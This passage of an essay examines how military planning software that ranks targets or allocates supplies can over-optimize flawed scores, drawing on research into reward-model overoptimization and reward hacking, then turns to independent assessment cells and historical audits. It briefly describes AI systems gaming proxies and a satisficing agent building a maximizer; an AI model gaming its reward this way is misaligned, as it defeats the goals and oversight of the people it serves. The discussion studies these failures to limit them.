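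Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-*n* formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both led to better answers, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A planning tool trained on a few hundred verdicts from officers might not justify much searching.

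Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection to reach the same point, so a limit that suits one method can be badly wrong for the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report the same rise and fall when developers train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

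Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since supplied one. In their model, the improvement in true reward can never exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), extra freedom gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

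The limit on *K* grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as much data justifies raising *K* by only 2.3. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on improvement by about 38 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best true reward. Their judge was also a reward model, so the rule still needs testing on human preferences.

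Both teams could locate the peak because they had a gold model to check against, but a headquarters at war has no equivalent. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Their main concern is losing control of such systems, a far more drastic failure than a bad target list. The same reasoning supports limiting optimization in a targeting tool, but it does not help determine where to set the limit.

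### Rare errors and long searches

Whether a longer search helps depends heavily on how often a score is wildly wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example of staff and software comparing options, that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that half of any lead is luck. Now suppose that one option in a thousand has an enormously inflated score, perhaps because it is a decoy. Any search that includes such an option will put it first. The table gives the average true value of the top-ranked option, in points above or below the average option:

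| Options compared | No inflated scores | Inflated options are of average value | Inflated options are 20 points worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 6.0 | −6.7 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 0.0 | −20.0 |

A staff that compared ten options at a time would hardly notice the difference between the columns. At 10,000 options, the flaw decides everything.

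In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove general versions of the first two patterns. If errors are unrelated to true value and light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, then selecting harder keeps improving the result. If errors are heavy-tailed but true value is not, huge errors are much more common and the selected options end up no better than average. The harmful pattern in the last column resembles the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed, in which the largest errors tend to go with the lowest true value. There, making the tail of the errors lighter caused true value to fall faster as the score rose, so a light tail does not prevent harm if the errors favour bad options.

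Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, which suggests gross errors are rare. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related. Their own reassuring result assumes they are unrelated, so this would mean the assumption often fails.

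In war, the enemy has a strong incentive to make them related. A militia that learns how the software scores targets can build decoys that score high and park real launchers where they score low. A targeting cell should therefore plan for something closer to the last column than the first.

### Thresholds and caps

The simplest limit is to accept any option that is good enough rather than seek the best one. Staff set a minimum score, and the software lists every option that reaches it, in no particular order. In the border war, it might list every launcher site that scores over 70. The officer choosing from the list could then consider things the formula leaves out, such as which roads families are using to go home. An allocation tool could bring every sector up to an adequate stock of shells before giving any sector more.

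Past strikes can help staff set the threshold. If strikes that scored 90 achieved no more than those that scored 70, there is no reason to require 90. A commander who keeps raising the threshold risks ending up close to simply picking the highest score. Suppose a thousand options include one decoy with an inflated score. The decoy is one of 200 options if 200 pass, but one of three if only three pass. Kwa and colleagues prove some of their results on tails for this kind of selection, as the threshold rises without limit.

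A threshold is also weaker when the software generates its own options. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute summary of research on limited optimization, notes that an agent told only to do well enough might build another agent that maximizes, since maximizing is an effective way to meet any threshold. A planning agent that can write and run programs might do this just by calling a standard optimizer.

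Staff can also cap how much any one indicator contributes to a decision. The cap has to apply to the indicator's points and not only its weight, because an indicator with 30 per cent of the weight will still dominate if it can reach 1,000 while the others stop at 100. If launchers can add at most 30 points out of 100, even a gross error in the software's count cannot add more than that.

A cap also hides some real differences. Kwa and colleagues point out that a share-trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore huge gains and losses, which are rare but account for much of what matters in finance. Likewise, a depot holding 300 rockets might score the same as one holding 30. Staff can reduce the problem by setting the cap at the highest value their evidence supports and having a person review anything that reaches it.

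Capping each indicator separately can fail when the indicators are related. If launchers destroyed, vehicles burned and crews killed can each add up to 30 points to a score out of 100, strikes on launcher sites can still earn 90. One cap should cover the whole group. When a score is used to allocate supplies, the equivalent is to limit the share of supplies that depends on it. Many Ukrainian units were in roughly that position in mid-2025, when they got only about a fifth of their drones through points.

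### Stopping early

Developers can save versions of a model during training and check each against a held-out indicator. Lambert's lecture slides on training from human feedback describe the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The developers keep a version from before the decline.

Once the system is in use, the equivalent is to limit the search. A target-ranking tool might compare 150 combinations and then stop, and an allocation tool might get a fixed number of rounds to reshuffle supplies. A limit on the number of options is better than a limit on time, because after a hardware upgrade an hour's search may cover a hundred times as many options without anyone having decided to search harder.

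Early stopping needs a check that gives results before training ends. Families may take months to return to the border districts, while a training run may finish in days, so developers would have to check the model against past campaigns, in which the enemy probably behaved differently. A noisy check can also show a false peak, and developers can recognize a real one only after passing it. During training, they can then go back to a saved version of the model. They cannot undo a strike, so a live system has to start with a small search and expand it only when results on the ground support doing so.

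### Penalties for leaving a trusted baseline

Designers can also penalize a system for departing from a baseline that people trust, such as the choices of experienced staff. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it rises and falls with what they want in the situations they know. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive much as humans do. But a system trained to maximize average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

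Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues measure departure from the baseline by another quantity, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is based on how many times more often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there than the baseline does, and it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. They prove that

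true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*,

with both improvements in standard deviations under the baseline. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1. If the proxy has improved by 1 standard deviation, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.5. If the proxy has improved by only 0.5, the bound is slightly below zero and no longer guarantees any improvement. The formula also suggests how strong to make the penalty: the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²), so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

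The penalty made a large difference in simulations. These are true rewards, so figures closer to zero are better:

| Simulated task | Baseline | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

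For traffic and insulin, the penalized systems did nearly as well as systems trained on the true reward. For the pandemic, the penalty prevented the damage but produced only a small gain. These results are somewhat better than real users could expect, because they come from the best of several penalty strengths, as judged by the true reward, which those users would not have.

The insulin simulation also shows why the penalty should cover situations as well as actions. A system can give doses only slightly smaller than the baseline's and still leave patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual doses, the more common method, failed to improve on the baseline in that simulation. Similarly, a planning tool could produce daily target lists that look much like the staff's own, yet over two months turn the campaign into a siege that no staff officer would have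 proposed. Staff should therefore check each day's list and also compare the state of the campaign with what they would have expected.

A penalty of this kind cannot draw on evidence about situations the baseline never reaches. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a system to do well under the worst true reward that would still have the stated correlation, *r*, with the proxy. They note that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in those situations, so it could be arbitrarily bad there. Their penalty has a relative strength of √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, which is 0.75 when *r* is 0.8 but 4.9 when *r* is 0.2. Their method did better than that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst cases across five simulated environments.

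The more common KL penalty is particularly weak against gross errors in the score. Suppose one option's score is a million points too high. Choosing that option in one extra decision per thousand raises the average score by 1,000 points but barely changes the system's behaviour, so the penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average in this way while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

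A headquarters also needs past cases with known true values to estimate *r*, and it has to choose a baseline worth staying close to. If the baseline were the habits of the planners who chose bombing targets by hamlet grade, a penalty that kept the software near it would preserve their mistake.

### Quantilizers

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a limit called a quantilizer. As MIRI's summary describes it, a quantilizer starts from a baseline set of options, such as plans that staff would ordinarily write, sorts them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* at 10 per cent, it discards the bottom nine-tenths and chooses among the rest without regard to score.

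Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the plans staff write would be disastrous. Choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth makes each plan in that tenth ten times as likely to be picked as choosing at random from all the plans. Even if every disastrous plan reaches the top tenth, the chance of picking one is therefore 1 per cent. A maximizer has no such bound, because it always picks a disastrous plan if that plan has the highest score.

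The same reasoning applies to average harm, which can be at most 1/*q* times the baseline's if harm is never negative. A smaller *q* gives higher scores and less protection. With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance of disaster in the example could reach 10 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent the bound offers no protection. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that quantilizing achieves the highest score of any method that never makes an option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the baseline.

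In the earlier example with the inflated scores, picking at random from the top tenth of 1,000 options gives a true value of about 8.5 even in the last column, where picking the top option gives −6.7. When no scores are inflated, the random pick gives about 8.8 and the top option 16.2, so this protection gives up nearly half the gain.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the baseline:

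- **The rate of disaster really is 0.1 per cent.** To be 95 per cent confident that it is no higher, staff would need about 3,000 comparable plans without a single disaster among them.
- **The plans come from the baseline.** If a language model writes 10,000 plans in the staff's style, the staff's own record does not apply to them.
- **Conditions have not changed.** Plans that were safe last year may not be safe after the neighbour's ally has moved its forces to the border.
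- **The worst case is tolerable.** A 1 per cent chance may be acceptable for a failed offensive, but not for a nuclear war. The limits that ministers refuse to trade away still have to remove options before the draw.

Repetition also weakens the bound, because small risks add up over many draws as they do over many strikes. After 100 independent draws, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, at least one disaster is more likely than not, compared with a chance of about 10 per cent if the staff had picked from their own plans at random. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A headquarters could draw less often by choosing one campaign plan from the best tenth instead of a new target every hour, but it would then need a record of many whole campaigns to know how often they end in disaster.

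LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a design that is easy to build, but a rough version for staff plans would be easy. For a weekly allocation of ammunition, planners could draft 50 complete schedules, score them and pick one of the best five at random. For target ranking, a random draw could decide which nominated targets go to legal and human review first. Commanders may dislike leaving any of this to chance, but it would also make their actions harder for an enemy to predict.

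### An adversary who does not hold back

The main objection to all these limits is that an enemy may not adopt them. A side that settles for a plan in the top tenth could lose to one whose software searches for the best. Marklund and colleagues favour constraints but accept that these also limit the value a system can produce. They describe reducing risk without losing capability as an important open problem.

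A higher score is not a military gain once it no longer tracks the objective. On the illustrative curve above, a force that compares 150 options does better than an enemy that compares 22,000, even though the enemy's score is higher. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, pursuing some proxy with some moderate degree of pressure beats acting without any information, however little the proxy reveals about the true objective. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that a useful setting exists, but a headquarters would still have to find it.

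The reply works only beyond the peak. Before it, a force that compares 6 options while its enemy compares 150 gives up a quarter of the possible gain and gets nothing in return. Since nobody knows exactly where the peak is, any cautious limit will sometimes sacrifice some advantage, and the loss will be largest where the score is nearly the same thing as the objective. Software that aims an interceptor at an incoming missile should probably search as hard as it can, because a hit is the objective. The limit needs to be much tighter for software that ranks targets for their effect on a government's willingness to negotiate.

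Maximizing can also be a disadvantage against an intelligent opponent. An enemy who works out the scoring formula can offer bait that scores just above every other option, and a system that always picks the highest score will take it every time. If the system instead accepts any option above a threshold, or chooses at random, the bait is only one of many options it might pick.

The experiments described here used language models and simulations of traffic, disease and medical treatment. None tested a military system or included an opponent planting false data. A defence ministry could learn more from a wargame that used the same planning tool in every round, but limited how hard it pursued any one indicator in only some of them, against a team free to build decoys. Human umpires, not the players or the tool, would have to judge each round by the political objective, and they would need to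 have no stake in which version won.

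## Setting up an independent assessment cell

A real campaign needs judges as impartial as the umpires in that wargame, and an independent assessment cell fills that role. Its members have to report what they think is happening, whereas a devil's-advocate unit argues the opposite case whether or not its members believe it.

Commanders use assessments to persuade as well as to learn. Mushen and Schroden found that some high-level commanders had chosen metrics and shaped assessments to show progress that fitted the message they wanted policymakers and the public to hear. This can happen without anyone lying, because a general who wants more troops next year has to convince a government that this year's troops achieved something, and his staff will tend to bring him the numbers that help.

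### Whom the cell answers to and who pays for it

NATO's command in Afghanistan created an Afghan Assessment Group within its headquarters in early 2009. The group began with weighted averages of many metrics, which its own head said "suck". General Stanley McChrystal, who took command that summer, moved it towards written judgements and tried to publish them, but his superiors overruled him. In 2010 General David Petraeus brought back mostly quantitative measures, displayed on a scale from red to green. General John Allen, who followed in 2011, had the group start again with written answers to strategic questions, a redesign Schroden helped with. Anyone tracing progress from 2009 to 2012 therefore had to compare four different kinds of report.

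A cell that reports above the commander can keep the same method when the commander changes. In the border war, it could report to the cabinet and send the same text to the defence minister, the commander and a committee of the legislature. Reporting only to the defence minister would be weaker, because a minister who argued for the campaign has almost as much at stake in it as the commander.

Whoever controls the cell's budget and posts can silence it without disputing its findings. The cabinet could fund the cell until a year after the troops leave, when the end condition falls due, and appoint its head for a fixed term. Removing the head early should require written reasons, sent to the legislature. A junior officer on loan to the cell will also think about her next promotion, so a board outside the command should decide it.

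### Evidence, drafts and disagreements

A cell that receives only the army's count of destroyed launchers can't check whether the claims are true, so it needs the outside data that Stumborg and colleagues recommend. Instead of reviewing every claim, it could pick 50 claimed launchers at random and examine satellite images of each. If 15 turn out to be decoys, the cell can estimate that about 30 per cent of all the claims are false, give or take 13 percentage points.

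The cell should also keep its own copies of the data it uses. In Iraq, American staff removed duplicates and errors from the military's database of incidents every week, and analysts in the field came to rely on the cleaned version. Mushen and Schroden report that the cleaned version seems to have been lost after the US withdrawal, while the uncleaned data survived.

Commanders should see the cell's drafts, because they will spot mistakes that outsiders miss. They could have five days to correct facts and identify secrets, but no power to change its judgements. The cell should log every change they request and save every draft.

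A commander who can edit the cell's reports can make them much less informative. Suppose ministers think a campaign is equally likely to be succeeding or failing, and the cell judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. When it reports success, ministers can be 80 per cent confident that the campaign is succeeding. If the commander can change half of the cell's unfavourable reports to favourable ones, ministers can be only 60 per cent confident in a report of success. If he can change all of them, ministers learn nothing from the reports. A commander who is winning therefore has a reason to want a cell whose reports he cannot edit.

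Ministers also need a rule for disagreements between the cell and the commander, or the two will negotiate wording that hides them. Both could send their views to the cabinet together within a week, each naming the observation that would change its mind. If the army says the militia is beaten and the cell says the militia is saving ammunition, they might agree in advance on what a month without shelling would show. The cabinet would then have to reply in writing. Ministers would do better to let the cell force an early cabinet vote on whether to continue than to let it halt operations itself, because that power would make it share responsibility for the campaign and soon give it a record of its own to defend.

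### Access to an automated system

When software ranks targets or allocates supplies, the cell needs logs of the data the system had, what it recommended, what the operator decided and how long the decision took. An operator who approved 80 recommendations in ten minutes probably did not review them. The logs should be stored where neither the operators nor an AI agent can alter them.

The cell also needs a stored copy of every model version. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and without the old version, nobody can tell whether the recommendations changed because of events in the war or because of the update.

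Rejected options are easy to forget because nobody acted on them. Suppose the software ranks 400 targets and staff see the top ten. The cell could draw 60 of the other 390 at random and ask experienced officers to judge them without seeing their scores. If three of the 60 belong near the top, about 20 of all 390 probably do. Finding none would be reassuring, but up to 5 per cent of the rejected options could still be serious omissions.

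If the cell has the right to rerun past decisions, it can test the formula itself. For example, it might double the weight on returning families and see which of last month's strikes drop out of the top ten. A fair rerun needs the data as they stood on the day, the same settings and the political objective in force at the time. Systems built on language models can give a different answer each time, so the cell may have to run each case 20 times and see how much the answers vary. A rerun shows only what the software would have recommended, so the cell still has to judge what would have happened next.

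AI developers have begun to give outsiders similar access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from the evaluator METR much the same access as an employee, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Those terms are a good starting point for a defence ministry, but a ministry has more secrets to protect and could easily stretch the meaning of "narrow". The cabinet and the legislature's committee should therefore receive the full text, and the public version should show where text has been removed. A law would also protect the cell's access better than an agreement, since a body that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

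### The Butt Report

In the summer of 1941, British bomber crews were giving encouraging accounts of their raids on Germany. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted to check these accounts against photographs taken from the aircraft. According to the history blog Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, willingly agreed, perhaps without realizing what the results might show.

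Lindemann gave the job to David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, who examined about 650 photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July and finished his report by 18 August. Only one in five aircraft sent out had come within five miles of the target. Among crews recorded as attacking, one in three had done so, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, but over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, it was one in ten. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles.

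Churchill wrote to Portal that "perhaps three-quarters of our bombs go astray". Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, objected that such inaccurate bombing could not have caused the damage Germany was known to have suffered. But the photographs came from his own aircraft, and Churchill had the report. The RAF treated navigation aids as more urgent, and in 1942 it formed a special force to find and mark targets for the other bombers.

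The RAF also changed its target. Planners had already begun to aim at German morale, although, as War on the Rocks points out, nobody quite knew what damaging it meant or how that would help to win the war. In February 1942 the Air Ministry made civilian morale, especially that of industrial workers, the main object of the bombing. Inaccuracy then mattered less, because a crew that could not find a factory could often still find a city. Bensusan-Butt had measured how well crews carried out their task, but his report gave ministers no evidence on whether destroying cities would end the war.

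Lindemann did not stay neutral either. In March 1942 he sent Churchill a paper arguing that bombing could make a large part of Germany's urban population homeless. The scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett thought he had overestimated the likely destruction by a factor of five or six. If a cell's patron becomes an advocate, the patron's numbers need an outside check.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

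The American strategy of attrition in Vietnam depended on knowing how large the enemy's force was. Annual losses of 100,000 would be a third of a force of 300,000 but only a fifth of a force of 500,000.

In 1967 the US command estimated enemy strength at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had concluded from captured documents that this was far too low, and by May the agency put the total at about half a million. Much of the gap came from part-time village militias. The command reasonably argued that they were poorly armed and could not mount offensives. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and traps that killed Americans, and that some of the dead in the body count came from their ranks. Including militia members in the body count but not in estimates of enemy strength would make the enemy appear to be shrinking faster than it was.

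Public relations also influenced the argument. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned in a cable that a higher total would contradict the image of success the command had been projecting and lead the press to draw gloomy conclusions.

The CIA had its own evidence and did not answer to the command, but the two had to produce a single national estimate. The agency conceded in September, and the estimate published in November counted 223,000 to 248,000 enemy troops, listed political organizers separately and left the militia out of the total. The Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on towns and cities across South Vietnam, began at the end of January 1968, and the CIA soon returned to higher figures.

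President Johnson's advisers would have had a better basis for judging the crossover point if they had received both counts of enemy strength and the reason for the gap, but the pressure to agree kept that information from them. Neither count would have predicted Tet, which also depended on the enemy's intentions.

### Public audits in Iraq and Afghanistan

In May 2007 Congress set 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government. It required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to report whether Iraq had met each one, and the White House to report whether progress was satisfactory. In early September GAO found that Iraq had met three, partly met four and failed to meet eleven. About ten days later the White House found satisfactory progress on nine.

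The results differ partly because the two assessors answered different questions. Iraq had set up a committee to review its constitution but had not approved any amendments, so it had made some progress without meeting the benchmark. Congress could have avoided much of the confusion by asking both assessors the same question.

GAO raised some ratings in response to comments from the Pentagon. Days before publication, an official who feared the findings would be weakened leaked a draft to *The Washington Post*, which let readers see what had changed. A published log of the changes would have been better.

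The audit had little effect on policy. Petraeus, then the commander in Iraq, testified the following week that the extra troops were working, and the president kept to his plan. Petraeus's more recent data proved a better guide to the violence. GAO had not seen a clear fall in attacks on civilians, but Mushen and Schroden record a dramatic fall in violence that began in 2007 and continued through 2008. GAO's harsher verdict on political reconciliation looks sounder, however.

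Congress created a special inspector general for Afghanistan who could send auditors into the field. His 2010 audit found that the coalition's ratings of Afghan army and police units overstated what the units could do. Insurgents had gained so much ground in one top-rated police district that the auditors could not safely visit it. The ratings also gave units a reason not to improve, because a unit with the top rating could lose its foreign mentors and support.

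The coalition had already begun to replace the rating system. In 2011 it changed the new system's highest category from "independent" to "independent with advisors", which made the top rating easier to reach. By 2017 the inspector general was publishing regular reports, and the American command classified much of the data he had been using on Afghan forces, citing a request from the Afghan government. In 2019 he reported that the command had stopped assessing which districts the government controlled, and the Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021.

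The inspector general was free to publish unwelcome findings, but the command could still change the scale and withhold the data. An assessment cell's charter should therefore list the records the cell is guaranteed access to and require the command to keep collecting them.

### Intelligence on Islamic State

In 2015 dozens of analysts at US Central Command, which ran the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, complained that their superiors were making their reports more optimistic. The heads of the command's intelligence directorate approved what the analysts wrote.

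Two inquiries followed. A task force of Republican members from three House committees found in 2016 that reports approved by senior leaders had typically been more positive than events justified. It also found that leaders had sometimes used accounts from coalition forces in the field to justify changing or withholding analysts' work. In a survey, about 40 per cent of the analysts who responded said that someone had tried to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in early 2017 that he could not substantiate the most serious charge, that leaders had falsified intelligence, but he found poor communication and management.

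Both conclusions can be true, because reports can become steadily more optimistic without anyone intending to deceive. An inquiry into intent is slow and often inconclusive. If the command had kept every draft and compared the tone before and after review, it could have found a consistent shift toward optimism within weeks, without accusing anyone.

### What separated the cells that changed policy

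Of these cases, the Butt Report had the clearest effect on policy. Bensusan-Butt's work went straight to a prime minister who wanted to know the answer and could act on it. He used evidence that the crews could not dispute from memory, and his question was narrow enough to settle in under four weeks. The RAF could also respond to his findings without stopping its bombing, by buying better equipment, training crews differently and choosing larger targets. That made them much easier for a commander to accept than a finding that a war cannot be won as planned.

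GAO and the Afghanistan inspector general had firmer legal independence than Bensusan-Butt, but they reported mainly to Congress, which did not direct the fighting. Their findings gave Congress and the public a record that the commanders had not written, which has some value even when policy stays the same. The CIA could reach the president but gave up its own figure to reach agreement. The analysts at Central Command had neither a separate reporting line nor control of their text.

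Five famous cases cannot establish a rule. People remember the Butt Report because it was dramatic and right, and they have probably forgotten reports by outside analysts that were wrong. The cases do suggest that independence achieves little unless someone with power over the campaign has to respond to the findings.

### The Pentagon's assessment offices since 2025

Three Pentagon offices did parts of this work until 2025. They supplied independent judgement on long-term military competition, whether weapons work, and harm to civilians, though none was a campaign assessment cell.

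The Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American and rival military power and advised the defense secretary directly. According to the research centre CNAS (2025), its original task was to give the secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including where problems and opportunities might arise. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reported. The Pentagon said it would rebuild the office to suit the department's priorities, and that October Hegseth restored it with a smaller budget and a lower status. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), from the Historical Office in the Office of the Secretary of War, still lists the office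 and its director's post as disestablished in July 2026 and names nobody in the post after March 2025, so the restored office does not seem to have regained its former role advising the secretary directly.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures such as malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, and it reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that a review found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

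GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

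A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites the same audit in reporting a fall from 126 posts to 30, so the starting figure depends on what one counts. By either count, the office has regained only some of the posts it lost. It had 265 weapons programmes on its oversight list in 2024 and 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per post rose from about three before the cuts to just under four in January 2026. That increase looks modest only because the list shrank; otherwise the ratio would have reached nearly six. An office judged by this ratio could therefore improve its result by overseeing fewer programmes.

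Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons with undocumented faults reaching troops. Halting a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the archive. The lawmakers' letter quotes GAO's finding that the senior civilians Hegseth removed had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

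By the end of July 2026 the office had also taken its annual reports off its public website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that they are now restricted to people with a department-issued card. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American vulnerabilities from the reports. The danger is real for new reports, since software can combine details that are harmless separately, but adversaries have had years to copy the old ones. The office still has a director and was analysing its workload in June. The 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office's legal duties, and the lawmakers say he is not doing so.

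The third group worked on civilian harm. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to prevent, track and respond to it, and set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that the centre once had about 30 staff and that the Army folded it into other policy offices. One Army official called the move streamlining, and another called it "strategic sidelining". Army Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre.

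According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), dated 13 May, found that the programme made progress until 2025 and that parts of the plan were then effectively shut down, possibly in breach of federal law. A letter from Representative Crow's office cites press reports that about 90 per cent of the work has ended, and ProPublica quotes the inspector general describing it as largely "inactive".

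The military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm, and the loss of data directly affected assessment of the Iran war. The Intercept (2026) reported that in May 2026 the commander of the war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. His own department had helped to create that gap in the evidence. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Software may help a small staff sort reports, but the results will be harder to check without the old records.

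The office responsible for the military's own use of AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

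The law required the testing office and the civilian protection centre to exist, but it did not prevent cuts to them. A legislature that wants a cell to survive should probably specify a minimum number of posts and a separate budget line, and give the cell control of its own archive. These protections might still fail if a secretary is willing to test the law.

### The case for staying close to operations

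The best argument against an independent cell is that outsiders often misunderstand what they see. Mushen and Schroden criticize centralized assessment in Iraq for dropping the local context that analysts needed to interpret the data. The Marines' headquarters in Anbar province did better in 2007, when a group drawn from across the staff met every week, rated key towns against written standards and gave the ratings directly to the commanding general.

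Analysts in Anbar also tracked the ratio of attacks started by friendly forces to those started by insurgents, because local planners believed that the insurgents' main advantage was choosing when to fight. Decision-makers at the headquarters found such measures useful. An analyst in the capital might have seen only that the total number of attacks was rising. Schroden supported the Anbar process, so his favourable view is partly a judgement of his own work, but his point about context is sound.

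Outside assessments also tend to arrive late. GAO published its review of the testing office 13 months after Hegseth ordered the cuts. The first phase of the Iran war lasted 38 days, so a cell that reported quarterly could have issued no reports during it. The Pentagon said it shrank the testing office because the office's extra functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and some independent checks do take time that a force at war may not have.

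Incentives can bias the cell as well as the command. A command drifts towards optimism, while a cell may drift towards pessimism because people rarely blame an auditor for excessive gloom. Ministers could ask both for dated forecasts, such as the chance that half of the displaced families will be home by March, and score each forecast by the square of its error, so that lower scores are better. If half do return by then, a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 and one of 30 per cent scores 0.49. One result proves little, but after 20 or 30 forecasts ministers would have some idea whose judgement to trust on which subjects.

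Distance and delay are easier to fix than a commander's stake in the result. The cell could station two or three of its people at the headquarters to attend the daily meetings and learn why a quiet week might be bad news. The cell would control their pay and promotion, and would replace one of them every few months so that they did not all adopt the staff's view. Those at the headquarters could send the cabinet a page each week on what had changed, while their colleagues spent longer on questions that need interviews or reruns. Bensusan-Butt's example suggests that even these studies can be quick when the question is narrow and the evidence already exists.

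## Reviewing the numbers with a qualitative red team

Scoring forecasts shows whose judgement to trust, but only on questions that somebody has thought to ask, so a red team looks for the ones that were missed. Before a headquarters adopts a metric, the team works out how the metric could improve while the political objective fails. During the campaign, it challenges the conclusions that commanders and ministers draw from the numbers. The assessment cell can employ and protect the team. The team may argue a case that it thinks only 20 per cent likely, as long as it says so.

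### Attacking a metric before anyone uses it

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a metric, which means imagining how people would game it before they have the chance. He relates this to the premortem, a method popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why. Manheim adds that organizations often run these exercises badly. A version for military metrics could take half a day:

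1. The staff who designed the metric hand over one page. It gives the political objective, the formula, the source of the data, the decisions that will depend on the score, and the reason for thinking that a higher score means progress.
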